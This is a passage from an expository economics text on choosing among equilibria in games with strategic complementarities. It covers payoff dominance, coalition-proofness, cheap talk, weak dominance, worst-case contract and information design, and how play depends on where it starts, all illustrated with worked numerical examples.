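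Milgrom and Roberts point out that a small increase by all the players from the greatest equilibrium benefits all of them whenever payoffs are smooth, spillovers are strictly positive and that equilibrium lies below the top of the players' ranges. At a best reply, a small increase in a player's own action has almost no effect on their payoff, but a small increase by everyone else brings a real gain. Vives and Vravosinos cite Rota-Graziosi's model of tax competition between governments, in which spillovers are positive and coordination makes every government better off.

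The prisoner's dilemma is an extreme case. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) uses a version in which two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so increasing differences hold, and each player gains when the other cooperates, so spillovers are positive. Both players defect in the only equilibrium, which is therefore the greatest and the best one, but both would prefer the outcome in which they both cooperate.

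"Everyone" also means only the players. When firms compete on price, they all prefer the equilibrium with the highest prices, but their customers prefer the one with the lowest.

### When the ranking reverses or breaks down

With negative spillovers, where players are worse off when others choose higher actions, the least equilibrium is best for everyone. In a bank run, spillovers are negative if withdrawing money counts as the higher action and positive if leaving it in the bank does. As long as all spillovers have the same sign, the analyst can order the actions so that the greatest equilibrium is best for everyone.

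Payoff dominance helps the case for the greatest equilibrium by partly answering Echenique's objection that the order is the analyst's choice. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium does, and relabelling the actions cannot change whether it meets this condition. The prediction that players will choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium is therefore based on their payoffs, and we use the order only to find the equilibrium.

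If spillovers are positive for some players and negative for others, those with positive spillovers like the greatest equilibrium best and the least one worst, while the rest have the opposite preference. The Cournot duopoly is an example, once the analyst has reversed the order for one firm. Milgrom and Roberts also discuss a model of oil exploration by Hendricks and Kovenock, in which a firm that drills early gives its rival information about what lies underground. Each firm prefers the equilibrium in which it drills early least often and its rival does so most often. When firms or consumers decide whether to adopt a new technology, those whom the old one served badly prefer the equilibrium with the widest adoption, and those whom it served well prefer the one with the narrowest. The players in such games have no shared preference that could select an equilibrium.

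We also can't tell from best replies which equilibrium the players prefer. Suppose each player in the three-level game also loses 8 whenever the other player chooses 2. This loss does not depend on the player's own action, so the best replies and equilibria stay the same, and the game still has increasing differences. But the least, middle and greatest equilibria now give each player 3, 6 and 2, so both players prefer the middle one.

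### Payoff dominance and focal points

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, which compares equilibria by how much players lose by deviating from each when unsure what the others will play. They argued that if rational players all know that one equilibrium is better for all of them, and that the others know this too, none of them has a reason to expect a theory of rational play to recommend a worse one.

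However, players choose actions, not equilibria, and each player's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Adding the penalty does not change a player's best action for any given belief about the other player, yet it changes the selection made by payoff dominance from 2 to 1. So the shared preference can affect play only by changing what the players expect. Harsanyi himself later stopped giving priority to payoff dominance.

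Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point offers one reason players might choose the equilibrium they all prefer. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without agreeing on a place beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Station. It had no special advantage as a meeting place, but it stood out, and each person could expect the other to notice this too. An equilibrium that is better for everybody may stand out in the same way. Sobel (2019) notes in *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games* that economists treat the largest equilibrium as salient in games with positive spillovers.

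I find this more persuasive than an appeal to rationality alone, but it makes the prediction depend on what the players notice, and other features of a game can stand out too. In the three-level game, action 2 offers the highest payoff, but only action 0 guarantees at least 3. A player who thinks the other will notice that action 0 is safe has a reason to choose it as well.

### Agreements that no group would break

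Players who can talk beforehand may not need a focal point. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, considered players who can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments. Even in a Nash equilibrium, a group of such players might gain by deviating together.

Some of these group deviations are not credible. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who plan to defect could agree to cooperate instead, but each would then break the new agreement. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group among the deviators has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. For a single player, every deviation is self-enforcing. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group of any size has a self-enforcing deviation that makes all its members better off. Mutual defection is therefore coalition-proof. In the three-level game, the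 equilibria at 0 and 1 are not coalition-proof, because the players can agree to move to 2 and neither then wants to back out.

Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *Coalition-Proofness and Correlation with Arbitrary Communication Possibilities*, found a general condition for coalition-proofness. *Coalition-proof Nash equilibria and weakly dominated strategies in aggregative games* (Shinohara, 2020) summarises it as requiring that a profile survive the repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions and be better for the players than every other surviving profile. Moreno and Wooders proved a parallel result for agreements that let players correlate their actions through a mediator. The greatest equilibrium meets Milgrom and Roberts's condition when spillovers are positive, because it is the highest surviving profile and no lower profile gives any player more.

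There is also a direct argument. Suppose some players deviate together from the greatest equilibrium while the others keep their actions fixed. With positive spillovers, a deviator can gain only if another deviator raises their own action. The deviators now face a smaller supermodular game among themselves. The descent from the top of that game leads back to their original actions, so these are its greatest equilibrium. If any deviator has gone higher, the new actions are not an equilibrium of the smaller game, and at least one deviator will want to deviate again.

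In their working paper *Strongly Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts conclude that if each player's payoff increases with the others' actions, the greatest equilibrium is the only one immune to incentive-compatible deviations by coalitions. The same is true of the least equilibrium if payoffs decrease with the others' actions.

This result is substantial because some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders describe a three-player version of matching pennies in which two players win if all three coins match and lose otherwise. In both pure equilibria, those two show the same side and the third player shows the other, so the two would win by turning their coins over together.

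### Why a promise may carry no information

Coalition-proofness assumes that players who reach a self-enforcing agreement will trust each other to keep it. Robert Aumann disputed this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), with an example in which two players have these payoffs:

| Own action | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 9 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to choose A, and also for both to choose B, which they both prefer. Suppose one player promises to choose B. A speaker who means it wants to be believed, since being believed gives the speaker 9 rather than 0. But a speaker who intends to choose A also wants to be believed, since that gives the speaker 8 rather than 7. The listener knows that the speaker would make the promise in either case, and so learns nothing from it.

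Positive spillovers, the condition that ranks the equilibria, also create this problem. They make a player want the others to choose higher actions whatever the player intends to do, and under strategic complementarities the others will do so if they expect the player to choose a higher action too. In the three-level game, a player who intends to choose 0 gets a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if the other chooses 2, and so has a reason to promise 2.

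If we change the 8 in Aumann's example to 6, the game still has increasing differences, and both players still prefer the equilibrium at B because it gives each of them 9 rather than 7. But a speaker who intends to choose A is now better off if the listener also chooses A, and so has no reason to promise B. This makes a promise to choose B informative. It also means that one of the spillovers is now negative, so the welfare theorem no longer applies and we can rank the equilibria only by comparing their payoffs directly.

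Joseph Farrell's test of credibility is easier to pass than Aumann's. Farrell requires only that a promise be self-committing, which means that a speaker who expects the listener to believe it wants to keep it. Aumann also requires it to be self-signalling, which means that the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. The promise to choose B is self-committing, because if the listener believes it and chooses B, the speaker gets 9 from keeping it and 8 from breaking it. On Farrell's view, Aumann's liar is making a mistake, because someone who expects to be believed should choose B.

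The weak point of this reply is its assumption that the speaker expects to be believed. If the speaker thinks that the listener will ignore the promise and choose A, the speaker should choose A too, and the listener will have been right to ignore the promise. Trust and distrust are both self-confirming, so adding a conversation to the game does not remove the selection problem. Farrell's reply works best when the speaker chooses the message and the action at the same time, while Aumann's objection is harder to answer when the speaker has already chosen an action in private.

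*Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, a test of Aumann's conjecture, reports that Farrell and Matthew Rabin agreed with Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would lead to efficient play anyway. Clark, Kay and Sefton's experiments in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (2001) give this suspicion some support, since communication moved play towards the better equilibrium.

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, spillovers, and cheap talk*, studied when talk is effective in two-player games where one player has private information about payoffs. They found conditions under which the players can communicate fully and coordinate on efficient equilibria, and others under which talk does not change the set of equilibria.

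Aumann's payoffs can illustrate both possibilities. Suppose that, with probability 1/5, the speaker has a private cost that makes A the better choice whatever the listener does. The listener should choose B only if the speaker will do so with probability at least 7/8. If the high-cost speaker still gains when the listener chooses B, both kinds of speaker will say whatever makes that most likely. The listener then cannot tell them apart, so the chance that the speaker will choose B is at most 4/5, and the listener chooses A with or without talk. But if the high-cost speaker would rather the listener chose A, that speaker can say so, and the listener can believe a promise of B.

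*Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020) gives more support to payoff dominance in coordination games where players have private preferences over the outcomes. In equilibria that players would not want to renegotiate after talking, they never miscoordinate, and they play the outcome they jointly prefer whenever there is one. This supports payoff dominance only for players who can renegotiate successfully, and Aumann doubted that they can.

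### Deleting weakly dominated actions

Another argument for the greatest equilibrium needs no conversation. An action is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. A cautious player who cannot rule out any action by the others has a reason to avoid it. Sobel gives an example with three actions for one player and two for the other, where the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

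| Row player | Column player plays R | Column player plays L |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| U | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

From lowest to highest, the row player's actions are D, M and U, and the column player's are R and L. The least equilibrium is (D, R) and the greatest is (U, L). No action is strictly dominated, so iterated strict dominance eliminates nothing. But D is weakly dominated by M, which gives the row player the same payoff against R and a higher one against L. Once D is deleted, L gives the column player a higher payoff than R against both M and U. The row player then chooses U, which leaves only the greatest equilibrium.

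The least equilibrium relied on a tie. Both D and M are best replies to R, and the usual iteration from the lowest profile selects the lower of the two. By increasing differences, the higher of two tied replies to the lowest profile does at least as well against any higher profile. Sobel's procedure therefore keeps the higher reply and deletes the lower one, and in this game the iteration then reaches the highest profile. For finite games, Sobel proves that the highest actions to survive this kind of deletion form an equilibrium, and so do the lowest. These equilibria may still differ, in which case the selection problem remains.

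In the three-level game, for example, each action is the only best reply to itself, so none is weakly dominated and all three equilibria survive. The payoff ties that Sobel uses would disappear after almost any small change in the payoffs, but they arise naturally in games with several stages, because many plans differ only in what a player would do in situations that never occur. Sobel shows that in some of these games, where an informed player sends messages to an uninformed one and both use monotone strategies, deleting weakly dominated strategies removes the equilibrium with meaningless messages whenever an informative one exists.

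Weak dominance can also remove the equilibrium that everyone prefers. Shinohara gives an example with these payoffs to each of two players:

| Own action | Other plays low | Other plays high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 3 |
| High | 1 | 3 |

This game has increasing differences and positive spillovers. The greatest equilibrium, in which both players choose high, pays each player 3 rather than the 2 they get if both choose low, and it is the only coalition-proof equilibrium. But high only ties with low if the other player chooses high, and does worse if the other player chooses low, so a cautious player now chooses low. Deleting weakly dominated strategies therefore leaves only the least equilibrium. Sobel warns that the payoff-dominant equilibrium may not survive this deletion, although it does in typical models with positive spillovers.

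More general results also show that ruling out weakly dominated actions can narrow the range of equilibria without necessarily favouring the greatest. Kultti and Salonen proved in 1997 that a supermodular game has a least and a greatest equilibrium among those that use no weakly dominated action. In *Iterated dominance in quasisupermodular games with strict single crossing property*, Salonen and Kultti (1998) showed that, under a stricter form of complementarity, these two equilibria can be found by deleting all weakly dominated actions once and then repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones.

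The usual defence of deleting weakly dominated actions is that players sometimes make mistakes, so the others might take any action. In finite games, Selten's perfect equilibria, which allow for small mistakes, never use weakly dominated actions. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2015), in *On equilibrium refinements in supermodular games*, show that they can when there are infinitely many actions. In one example, two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. The second player gets 1 for choosing exactly 1 and nothing otherwise. The first player's payoff is the second player's number, except that the first player gets −1 if their own number is below 1/2 and the second player chooses exactly 0.

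Any number below 1/2 is therefore weakly dominated for the first player. But if the second player's mistakes are spread over the whole interval, the probability that the second player chooses exactly 0 can be zero, and then the first player has no reason to avoid low numbers. The equilibrium in which the first player chooses 0 and the second chooses 1 is perfect even though the first player's action is weakly dominated. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean give another example with continuous payoffs, so this can happen without a sudden drop in payoffs.

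## The case for the least equilibrium: plan for the worst

Someone who designs a contract or policy may not want to rely on the players reaching the equilibrium they all prefer. Suppose a manager offers a team bonuses that leave two equilibria, one where everyone works and one where everyone shirks. To find what the bonuses guarantee, the manager can work out how the firm will do if the team settles on the least equilibrium, where everyone shirks. Worst-case selection means choosing the contract or policy that does best under this assumption.

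*Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) sets out a common framework for this approach. A principal, such as an employer, wants everyone to take the high action and looks for the cheapest payments that achieve this even in the least equilibrium. If everyone takes the high action in the least equilibrium, no other equilibrium can lie above it, so it is the only one. Planning for the least equilibrium therefore means removing every other equilibrium, which economists call unique implementation.

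Planning for the worst case does not require forecasting it. The manager may think that the team will probably work and still pay to rule out the alternative, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, also treat the least equilibrium as a worst case, but they mention two arguments for forecasting it. One is that the players are sometimes best off there. For example, a seller may ask buyers to sign exclusive contracts that keep a rival out of the market. If signing counts as the higher action, all the buyers may prefer the least equilibrium, in which nobody signs. The other argument, from Cooper, is that players stick to what they did in the past unless switching is the only choice they can justify. Evidence about behaviour could count against either argument,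 but a designer who only wants a guarantee does not rely on them.

### Two workers and a bonus

Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, studied how a firm should reward a team when it sees only whether the team's project succeeds. Suppose there are two workers, and working costs each of them 1. The project succeeds with probability 1 if both work, 0.5 if one works and 0.25 if neither does. If the firm promises a worker a bonus of b for success, the worker's expected payoffs are these:

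| Own choice | Other shirks | Other works |
|---|---|---|
| Shirk | b/4 | b/2 |
| Work | b/2 − 1 | b − 1 |

Working instead of shirking changes a worker's payoff by b/4 − 1 if the other worker shirks and by b/2 − 1 if the other works. The second amount is larger, so the game has increasing differences. A bonus of 2 is just enough for a worker who expects the other to work, but a worker who expects the other to shirk needs 4. If the firm offers both workers slightly more than 2, both working is an equilibrium, and so is both shirking.

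To remove the bad equilibrium, the firm must make working worthwhile for at least one worker even if that worker expects the other to shirk. It can do this by offering one worker a bonus of slightly more than 4. That worker will work whatever the other does, and the other, knowing this, will work for slightly more than 2. Both workers then work in the only equilibrium, and the total bonus rises from about 4 to about 6.

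The two workers are identical and do the same job, but one earns twice as much as the other. If the firm split the 6 equally, joint shirking would still be an equilibrium, because with a bonus of 3, a worker who expects the other to shirk gets 0.75 from shirking and 0.5 from working. To remove that equilibrium with equal bonuses, the firm would have to offer each worker more than 4, for a total of more than 8.

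The guarantee becomes much more expensive in larger teams. Suppose each additional shirker halves the probability of success. A worker who expects everyone else to work still needs a bonus of 2, but the required bonus doubles with each colleague they expect to shirk. For three workers, the guarantee requires bonuses of 8, 4 and 2, which total 14, while a total of 6 is enough to make joint work an equilibrium. For ten workers, the guarantee requires a total of 2,046 instead of 20.

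Winter proved that the cheapest reward scheme that guarantees effort from every worker gives each a different reward if and only if the technology has increasing returns to scale, meaning that each additional worker raises the probability of success by more than the one before. Winter also found that negligible differences between workers can lead to large differences in their rewards.

### Ranking the players

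Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied a principal who contracts separately with several agents, when each contract also affects the other agents. Segal asked what changes if the principal cannot steer the agents to its preferred equilibrium, or has to offer them all the same contracts. When the agents' actions are complements, the cheapest way to guarantee that they all take the high action is to "divide and conquer". The principal ranks the agents and pays each just enough to take the high action when only the agents ranked ahead do. With slightly higher payments, the first agent takes the high action whatever the others do, the second takes it because the first does, and so on.

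No cheaper payments can provide the guarantee. Suppose some set of payments leaves the high action by everyone as the only equilibrium. Then everyone taking the low action is not an equilibrium, so at least one agent wants to move up from there. After each move, until everyone is on the high action, another agent must want to move up, because otherwise play would have reached another equilibrium. Each agent was willing to move when only the earlier ones had, so each receives at least the payment that a ranking in this order would give them.

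A designer can also use the climb in games with more than two actions. In the three-level game, a designer who wants both players to choose 2 can pay the first player slightly more than 6 for choosing 2. This makes 2 the first player's best choice even if the second player chooses 0, and the second player then chooses 2 without any payment.

Leading the players up in steps is cheaper. The designer could promise the first player 2.1 for choosing 1 or 0.2 for choosing 2, and promise the second player 3.1 for choosing 2. If both start at 0, the first player moves to 1, which now gives 3.1 rather than 3. The second player then moves to 2, which gives 6.1 rather than the 6 from choosing 1. Finally, the first player moves to 2 and gets 10.2 rather than 10.1. The climb ends at the highest profile, so that profile is the only equilibrium. The designer pays 3.3 in total, and never pays the 2.1 that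 started the climb, because the first player does not end up at 1.

Complementarity makes the guarantee expensive. As Vives and Vravosinos point out, when players want to do less if others do more, the smallest payments that make high effort an equilibrium also make it the only one. Suppose the two workers' project succeeded with probability 1, 0.75 or 0.25 when two, one or none of them worked. A bonus slightly above 4 would make working worthwhile for someone whose colleague works, and even more so for someone whose colleague shirks, so the only equilibrium would be for both to work.

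### Investors and buyers

*Raising Capital from Heterogeneous Investors* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2020) applies the ranking method to a firm that needs money from several investors. In the paper's example, one investor has 10 units of capital and the other has 20. The project needs an unknown amount, and every amount from 0 to 30 is equally likely. Either investor could instead earn a safe return of 10 per cent.

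If both invest, the project is certain to succeed, so a return of 10 per cent is enough to make this an equilibrium, at a total cost to the firm of 3. But if either expects the other to stay out, the project looks risky and the safe asset is better. The firm must therefore persuade one of them to invest alone. With only the small investor's money, the project succeeds with probability 1/3, so the small investor would need a return of 30 per cent, and the total cost would be 5. With only the large investor's money, the probability is 2/3, so a return of 15 per cent is enough, and the total cost is 4. The large investor gets the better terms because their money makes success fairly likely.

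If we move 4 units of capital from the small investor to the large one, the large investor needs only 12.5 per cent and the total cost falls to 3.6. Under a condition that most commonly used probability distributions satisfy, larger investors always receive higher returns than smaller ones, and a more unequal distribution of capital lowers the firm's costs, so the firm prefers to raise money from the richest investors. Halac and colleagues note that large investors in private equity do get preferential terms, which fits the model, though other explanations are possible.

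The model also explains why the firm refunds its investors if the project fails. The firm expects everyone to invest, so it thinks failure is unlikely. An investor near the front of the ranking has to be willing to invest even if those further back stay out, so they give failure more weight. The promise of a refund is therefore worth more to the investor than the firm expects it to cost.

All of this depends on the firm making separate contracts. Suppose it could promise the small investor 30 per cent if the other investor stays out and 10 per cent if the other takes part. Both would then invest and the firm would pay only 10 per cent, so the guarantee would add nothing to its costs. Halac and colleagues assume that firms often cannot write contracts that depend on what third parties do. In the two-worker example, the firm cannot because it does not see who works.

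Sellers face a similar problem when a product becomes more useful as more people buy it. In an example from Halac, a buyer's benefit is their taste for the product times the share of people who buy it. Tastes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller who could choose the equilibrium would charge everyone about 0.22, and about two thirds would buy. But if everyone faces the same positive price, nobody buying is also an equilibrium.

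To rule this out, the seller offers different people different prices, ranging from almost nothing to 0.28. The lowest prices attract some buyers even when hardly anyone else is buying. Their purchases make the product worth having at slightly higher prices, which brings in more buyers, and the process repeats. About 72 per cent of people end up buying, more than in the seller's favourite equilibrium with a single price. In return for the guarantee, the seller accepts about 10 per cent less revenue than in that equilibrium.

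### Hiding the ranks

Winter's firm announces its bonuses publicly, so both workers know who has the large one. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021) found that a firm can guarantee effort more cheaply by offering bonuses privately.

Suppose the firm tosses a coin to decide whether the first worker's bonus is slightly above 4 or slightly above 2, and tells only that worker the result. With the larger bonus, the first worker works whatever the second does, so the second knows that the first will work with probability at least 1/2. At a probability of 1/2, a bonus of b makes working worth 3b/8 − 1 more to the second worker than shirking, so a bonus slightly above 2.67 is enough to make the second worker work. The first worker can infer this and is therefore willing to work even with the smaller bonus. The firm pays about 5.67 on average, rather than 6.

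It can save more by keeping both workers uncertain. Suppose it draws one of three pairs of bonuses with equal probability: 4 and 2.67, 2.67 and 2.67, or 2.67 and 2, with a little added to each bonus. If the first worker gets 4, he works. If the second gets 2.67, she thinks the first is equally likely to have 4 or 2.67, so she works. If the first gets 2.67, he thinks the second is equally likely to have 2.67 or 2, so he works too. If the second gets 2, she knows that the first has 2.67 and will work, so she also works. The average cost is 5.56. With longer chains of this kind, both workers almost always get about 2.67, and the total approaches 5.33.

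This is cheaper because reassurance has diminishing returns. A worker who is sure that the other will shirk needs a bonus of 4, one who thinks the chances are even needs 2.67, and one who is sure that the other will work needs 2. Two workers who both think the chances are even therefore cost about 5.33 in total, compared with 6 for one who is sure the other will shirk and one who is sure the other will work. The method also removes the discrimination, since identical workers get almost identical bonuses. Halac and colleagues conclude that, in this model, the cheapest guarantee discriminates only if contracts have to be public, so rules that force firms to disclose pay could make it less equal.

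However, the saving disappears if workers can show each other their contracts, which may be one reason many firms discourage employees from discussing pay. The firm must also be able to commit to the distribution from which it draws the bonuses. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if offers are private and agents hold passive beliefs, meaning an agent who receives an unexpected offer does not change their beliefs about what the others received. A generous private offer to one agent therefore does not reassure the others.

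### What information can guarantee

Some designers cannot pay the players but can control what they learn. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi studied this problem in supermodular games with two actions. In their main example, two players decide whether to invest. Investing costs the first player 7 and the second player 8. Each investor gets 3 if the other also invests, and another 9 if economic conditions are good. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and only the designer can find out which. The designer wants as much investment as possible.

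If the designer could choose the equilibrium, it would always advise the first player to invest, and would advise the second to invest whenever conditions are good and 80 per cent of the time when they are bad. When the second player gets advice to invest, the chance that conditions are good is 5/9. Investing then brings an expected 5 from good conditions and 3 from the first player's investment, which just covers the cost of 8. On average, 1.9 players invest.

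But it is also an equilibrium for both players to ignore the advice and never invest. If the second player never invests, the first expects to lose 2.5 by investing, since an even chance of 9 is worth 4.5 and investing costs 7. If the first player never invests, the second loses 3 by investing, even when advised to invest.

To get investment in the least equilibrium, the designer needs to satisfy a stronger condition, which Morris and colleagues call sequential obedience. It requires that if the designer advised players to invest one at a time, in an order that may be random, each player would strictly prefer to follow the advice even if they thought that only the players before them would do so. Players do not know their place in the order, so they average over the places they might have.

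Suppose the designer announces bad news half the time when conditions are bad, and otherwise encourages both players to invest. After encouragement, conditions are good with probability 2/3. The first player then expects to lose 1 by investing alone and to gain 2 if both invest. The second player expects to lose 2 alone and to gain 1 if both invest. Suppose also that the order puts the first player ahead of the second with probability 2/3. Both players' average gains are then zero: 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0 for the first and 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0 for the second. If the designer encourages investment slightly less often when conditions are bad, both averages become positive and the condition holds. The designer can therefore guarantee almost 1.5 investors on average, compared with 1.9 when it can choose the equilibrium.

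The designer achieves this by giving each player a private number, because after a public announcement each player could still expect the other not to invest. The designer draws a starting number at random from a very wide range and adds each player's place in the order to get their number. Players cannot tell from their number whether they are first or second. The designer also ensures that a player who sees the number 1 is almost certain that conditions are good, and so invests whatever the other does. A player who sees 2 knows that the other has either 1 or 3. If the other has 1, they will invest, and by the calculation above the chance of this is enough to make investing worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to a player who sees 3, and so on through all the numbers.

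The method works only if there are some conditions under which every player would invest whatever the others do. Otherwise the chain of reasoning could not start. Given such conditions, Morris and colleagues prove that sequential obedience is necessary and almost sufficient for a designer to bring about an outcome in the least equilibrium. Sequential obedience closely resembles the ranking of agents used by Segal and Winter, except that its ranking is random and the players do not see it.

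The guarantee also changes which outcome is best for the designer. When the designer in the example can choose the equilibrium, it sometimes gets only the first player to invest. When it needs the guarantee, either both players invest or neither does. Morris and colleagues prove that this perfect coordination is optimal in a class of games with a potential, a function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff when that player switches action. The result requires that the players not differ too much and that the designer not prefer to have only some of them take the high action.

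Inostroza and Pavan studied a related problem with an application to stress tests, in which a regulator examines a bank and decides what to tell its investors. The investors already have some private information, and the regulator assumes they will coordinate on the response it likes least. Inostroza and Pavan found that the regulator loses nothing by aiming for perfect coordination, so that after the disclosure either all the investors support the bank or none do. Halac and colleagues report that Inostroza and Pavan also showed that telling different investors different things can help, by the same divide-and-conquer logic.

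The gap between 1.9 and 1.5 investors arises when the designer must provide all its information before the players act. In *Informational Puts*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024) let the designer release information over time in coordination games with two actions. The designer says nothing as long as players choose the action it wants. If they start to lose confidence, it releases public information that may restore it. Under this policy, the largest equilibrium that the designer could bring about becomes the only one, so the designer gives up nothing by requiring a guarantee. The designer also has no reason to abandon the policy later, so players don't have to rely on its promises.

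A designer who can choose the equilibrium needs only to recommend an action to each player. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, proves that when players lack information about the game, recommendations alone are enough in general only for a designer who assumes the best equilibrium. In the paper's example, each of two players has a target action, and one player, chosen at random, does best by choosing the target whatever the other does. If the designer tells the players only their targets, neither knows which player was chosen, and both disobeying is an equilibrium. If the designer also tells each player whether they were chosen, obedience is the only equilibrium. In games where players already know the payoffs, recommendations are also enough for a designer who assumes the worst equilibrium, because the players can always ignore them and play the worst Nash equilibrium.

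*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) uses sequential obedience to design information for many interacting agents. It describes the agents themselves as conservative, because they act on the most cautious belief about how many others will cooperate. The mathematics is the same as for a cautious designer, but the assumption is now a prediction about the agents, so it needs evidence of how they behave.

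### Does caution cost too much?

The main objection to worst-case selection is that the designer overpays if the players would have coordinated anyway. Winter's own model is an example. Yuan (2026) points out in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* that Winter also proved that bonuses slightly above 2 are enough if the workers play a coalition-proof equilibrium. Two colleagues who can talk and trust each other would agree to work, and neither would want to break the agreement, so the larger bonus would be wasted on them.

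How much this matters depends on what failure would cost. Suppose success is worth 20 to the firm. With the small bonuses, the firm makes about 16 if both work and an average of 4 if both shirk. With the guarantee, it makes about 14 for certain, which is 2 less than the small bonuses would earn if both worked and 10 more than they would earn if both shirked. The guarantee is the better choice if the firm thinks the chance of joint shirking is more than 1/6. A firm with good evidence that its teams will work should pay the small bonuses, but a strict worst-case rule would prevent it from using that evidence.

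One reply is that the cautious contract is often best even for less pessimistic designers. Chan proves this for a large class of games with a potential in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*. One rule milder than worst-case selection predicts the equilibrium with the highest potential. Chan's ranking scheme is optimal under every rule more pessimistic than that one.

For example, suppose two agents decide whether to join a project, and the principal can see who joins. Joining costs an agent 2 alone and 1 if the other joins too. Payments of 1 each make joint participation an equilibrium, and payments of 2 and 1 guarantee it. If we set the potential to 0 when neither joins, it equals the total payments minus 3 when both do, so joint participation has the highest potential only if the principal pays more than 3 in total. This is the same total as under the guarantee, so a principal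 who holds the milder view would save nothing, and only a more optimistic one would pay less.

A second reply is that better contracts can reduce what the firm pays to plan for the worst. Yuan's contract guarantees effort publicly, without discrimination and at almost no extra cost, though it relies on more demanding reasoning by the workers. In the two-worker example, the firm could ask the first worker to choose publicly between two contracts. "Collaborate" gives each worker a bonus of 2.1, while "Monopolize" gives the first worker 4.15 and the second nothing.

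A first worker who chose to collaborate and then shirked would get at most 1.05, but would get 1.075 by monopolizing and working alone. So if the first worker chooses to collaborate, the second can infer that the first intends to work, and will work too. Collaborating and working then gives the first worker 1.1, which is better than monopolizing. The firm pays 4.2, little more than the 4 needed to make joint work an equilibrium.

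There is still a Nash equilibrium in which the first worker monopolizes because both would shirk after a choice to collaborate. Yuan rules it out by repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies, which relies on the second worker drawing an inference from the first worker's choice. The guarantee therefore fails if the second worker regards a choice to collaborate as a mistake or concludes nothing from it.

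Winter's more expensive contract requires far fewer steps of reasoning than the private numbers in the investment example. One worker has a reason to work whatever the other does, and the other needs only to see this. Since the game has a single equilibrium, Milgrom and Roberts's results on learning also imply that adaptive players will end up working even if they never reason about each other. In the investment example, a player who sees a high number invests only if the reasoning holds at every lower number. Simpler signals are sometimes enough. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) show that in games with two actions and a very large number of identical players, the designer can achieve the best guaranteed outcome by letting each player observe conditions with a small private error.

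## The case that the starting point decides

A designer can plan for the least equilibrium without asking whether players would reach it. Sometimes we have good evidence about whether they would, because we know where play begins. Nobody uses a new technology when it first appears, so play starts at the lowest profile. If each person finds the technology worth adopting only once enough others have, players who keep replying to what they see climb to the least equilibrium and stop. The existence proof used this climb only to construct an equilibrium, but here it describes what people do. With an old standard that everybody uses, play starts at the highest profile. If support for the standard weakens, play descends to the greatest equilibrium that remains and stops there.

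This view often leads to a different prediction from payoff dominance. In the three-level game, players who have always chosen 0 will keep choosing 0 and earning 3, although each would earn 10 at the greatest equilibrium.

### When everyone wants to move the same way

The same reasoning applies when play starts between the top and the bottom. Suppose that every player's best reply at the start is at or above their current action, and that all players keep replying simultaneously to the others' last choices. Vives proved in 1990 that play then rises step by step to an equilibrium, and that it falls to one in the same way if every best reply is at or below the current action. Vives and Vravosinos state the result for supermodular games with continuous payoffs. As in the existence proof, if the first step lowers nobody's action, no later step does.

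In the seven-level game, a player's best reply is 1 if the other player chooses a level below 3, and 5 if the other chooses a level above 3. Players who both start at 2 therefore fall to 1, and players who both start at 4 rise to 5. They stay at the middle equilibrium only if both start at 3.

When play climbs, it stops at the lowest equilibrium at or above the start, because it cannot pass an equilibrium that it began below. That equilibrium may be a middle one. In the earlier game with levels from 0 to 8 and equilibria at 1, 4 and 7, players who start at 3 climb to 4 and stop. So the starting point is a reason to predict the greatest or least equilibrium only if play begins close enough to that end.

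Vives's condition fails if the players want to move in opposite directions. Suppose one player in the seven-level game starts at 2 and the other at 4. The player at 2 wants to go up to 5, and the player at 4 wants to go down to 1. If they move together, they swap between 5 and 1 forever. If they take turns, both end up at 5 if the player at 2 moves first, and at 1 if the player at 4 does.

### The equilibria within reach

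Neary works out how far play can move from any starting point, including mixed ones like this. The analysis covers supermodular games with two actions, low and high, in which no player is ever indifferent between them. Players who are not choosing their best reply switch to it one at a time, in any order.

The method separates moves up from moves down. In "contagion up", only players on low who would rather be on high may switch, and in "contagion down", only players on high who would rather be on low may switch. Neary uses these processes to find the limits of ordinary play, in which people move both ways, and does not offer either as a realistic account of behaviour. Each process ends after at most one switch per player. It ends at the same profile whatever the order of moves, because one player's switch never removes another player's reason to make the same switch.

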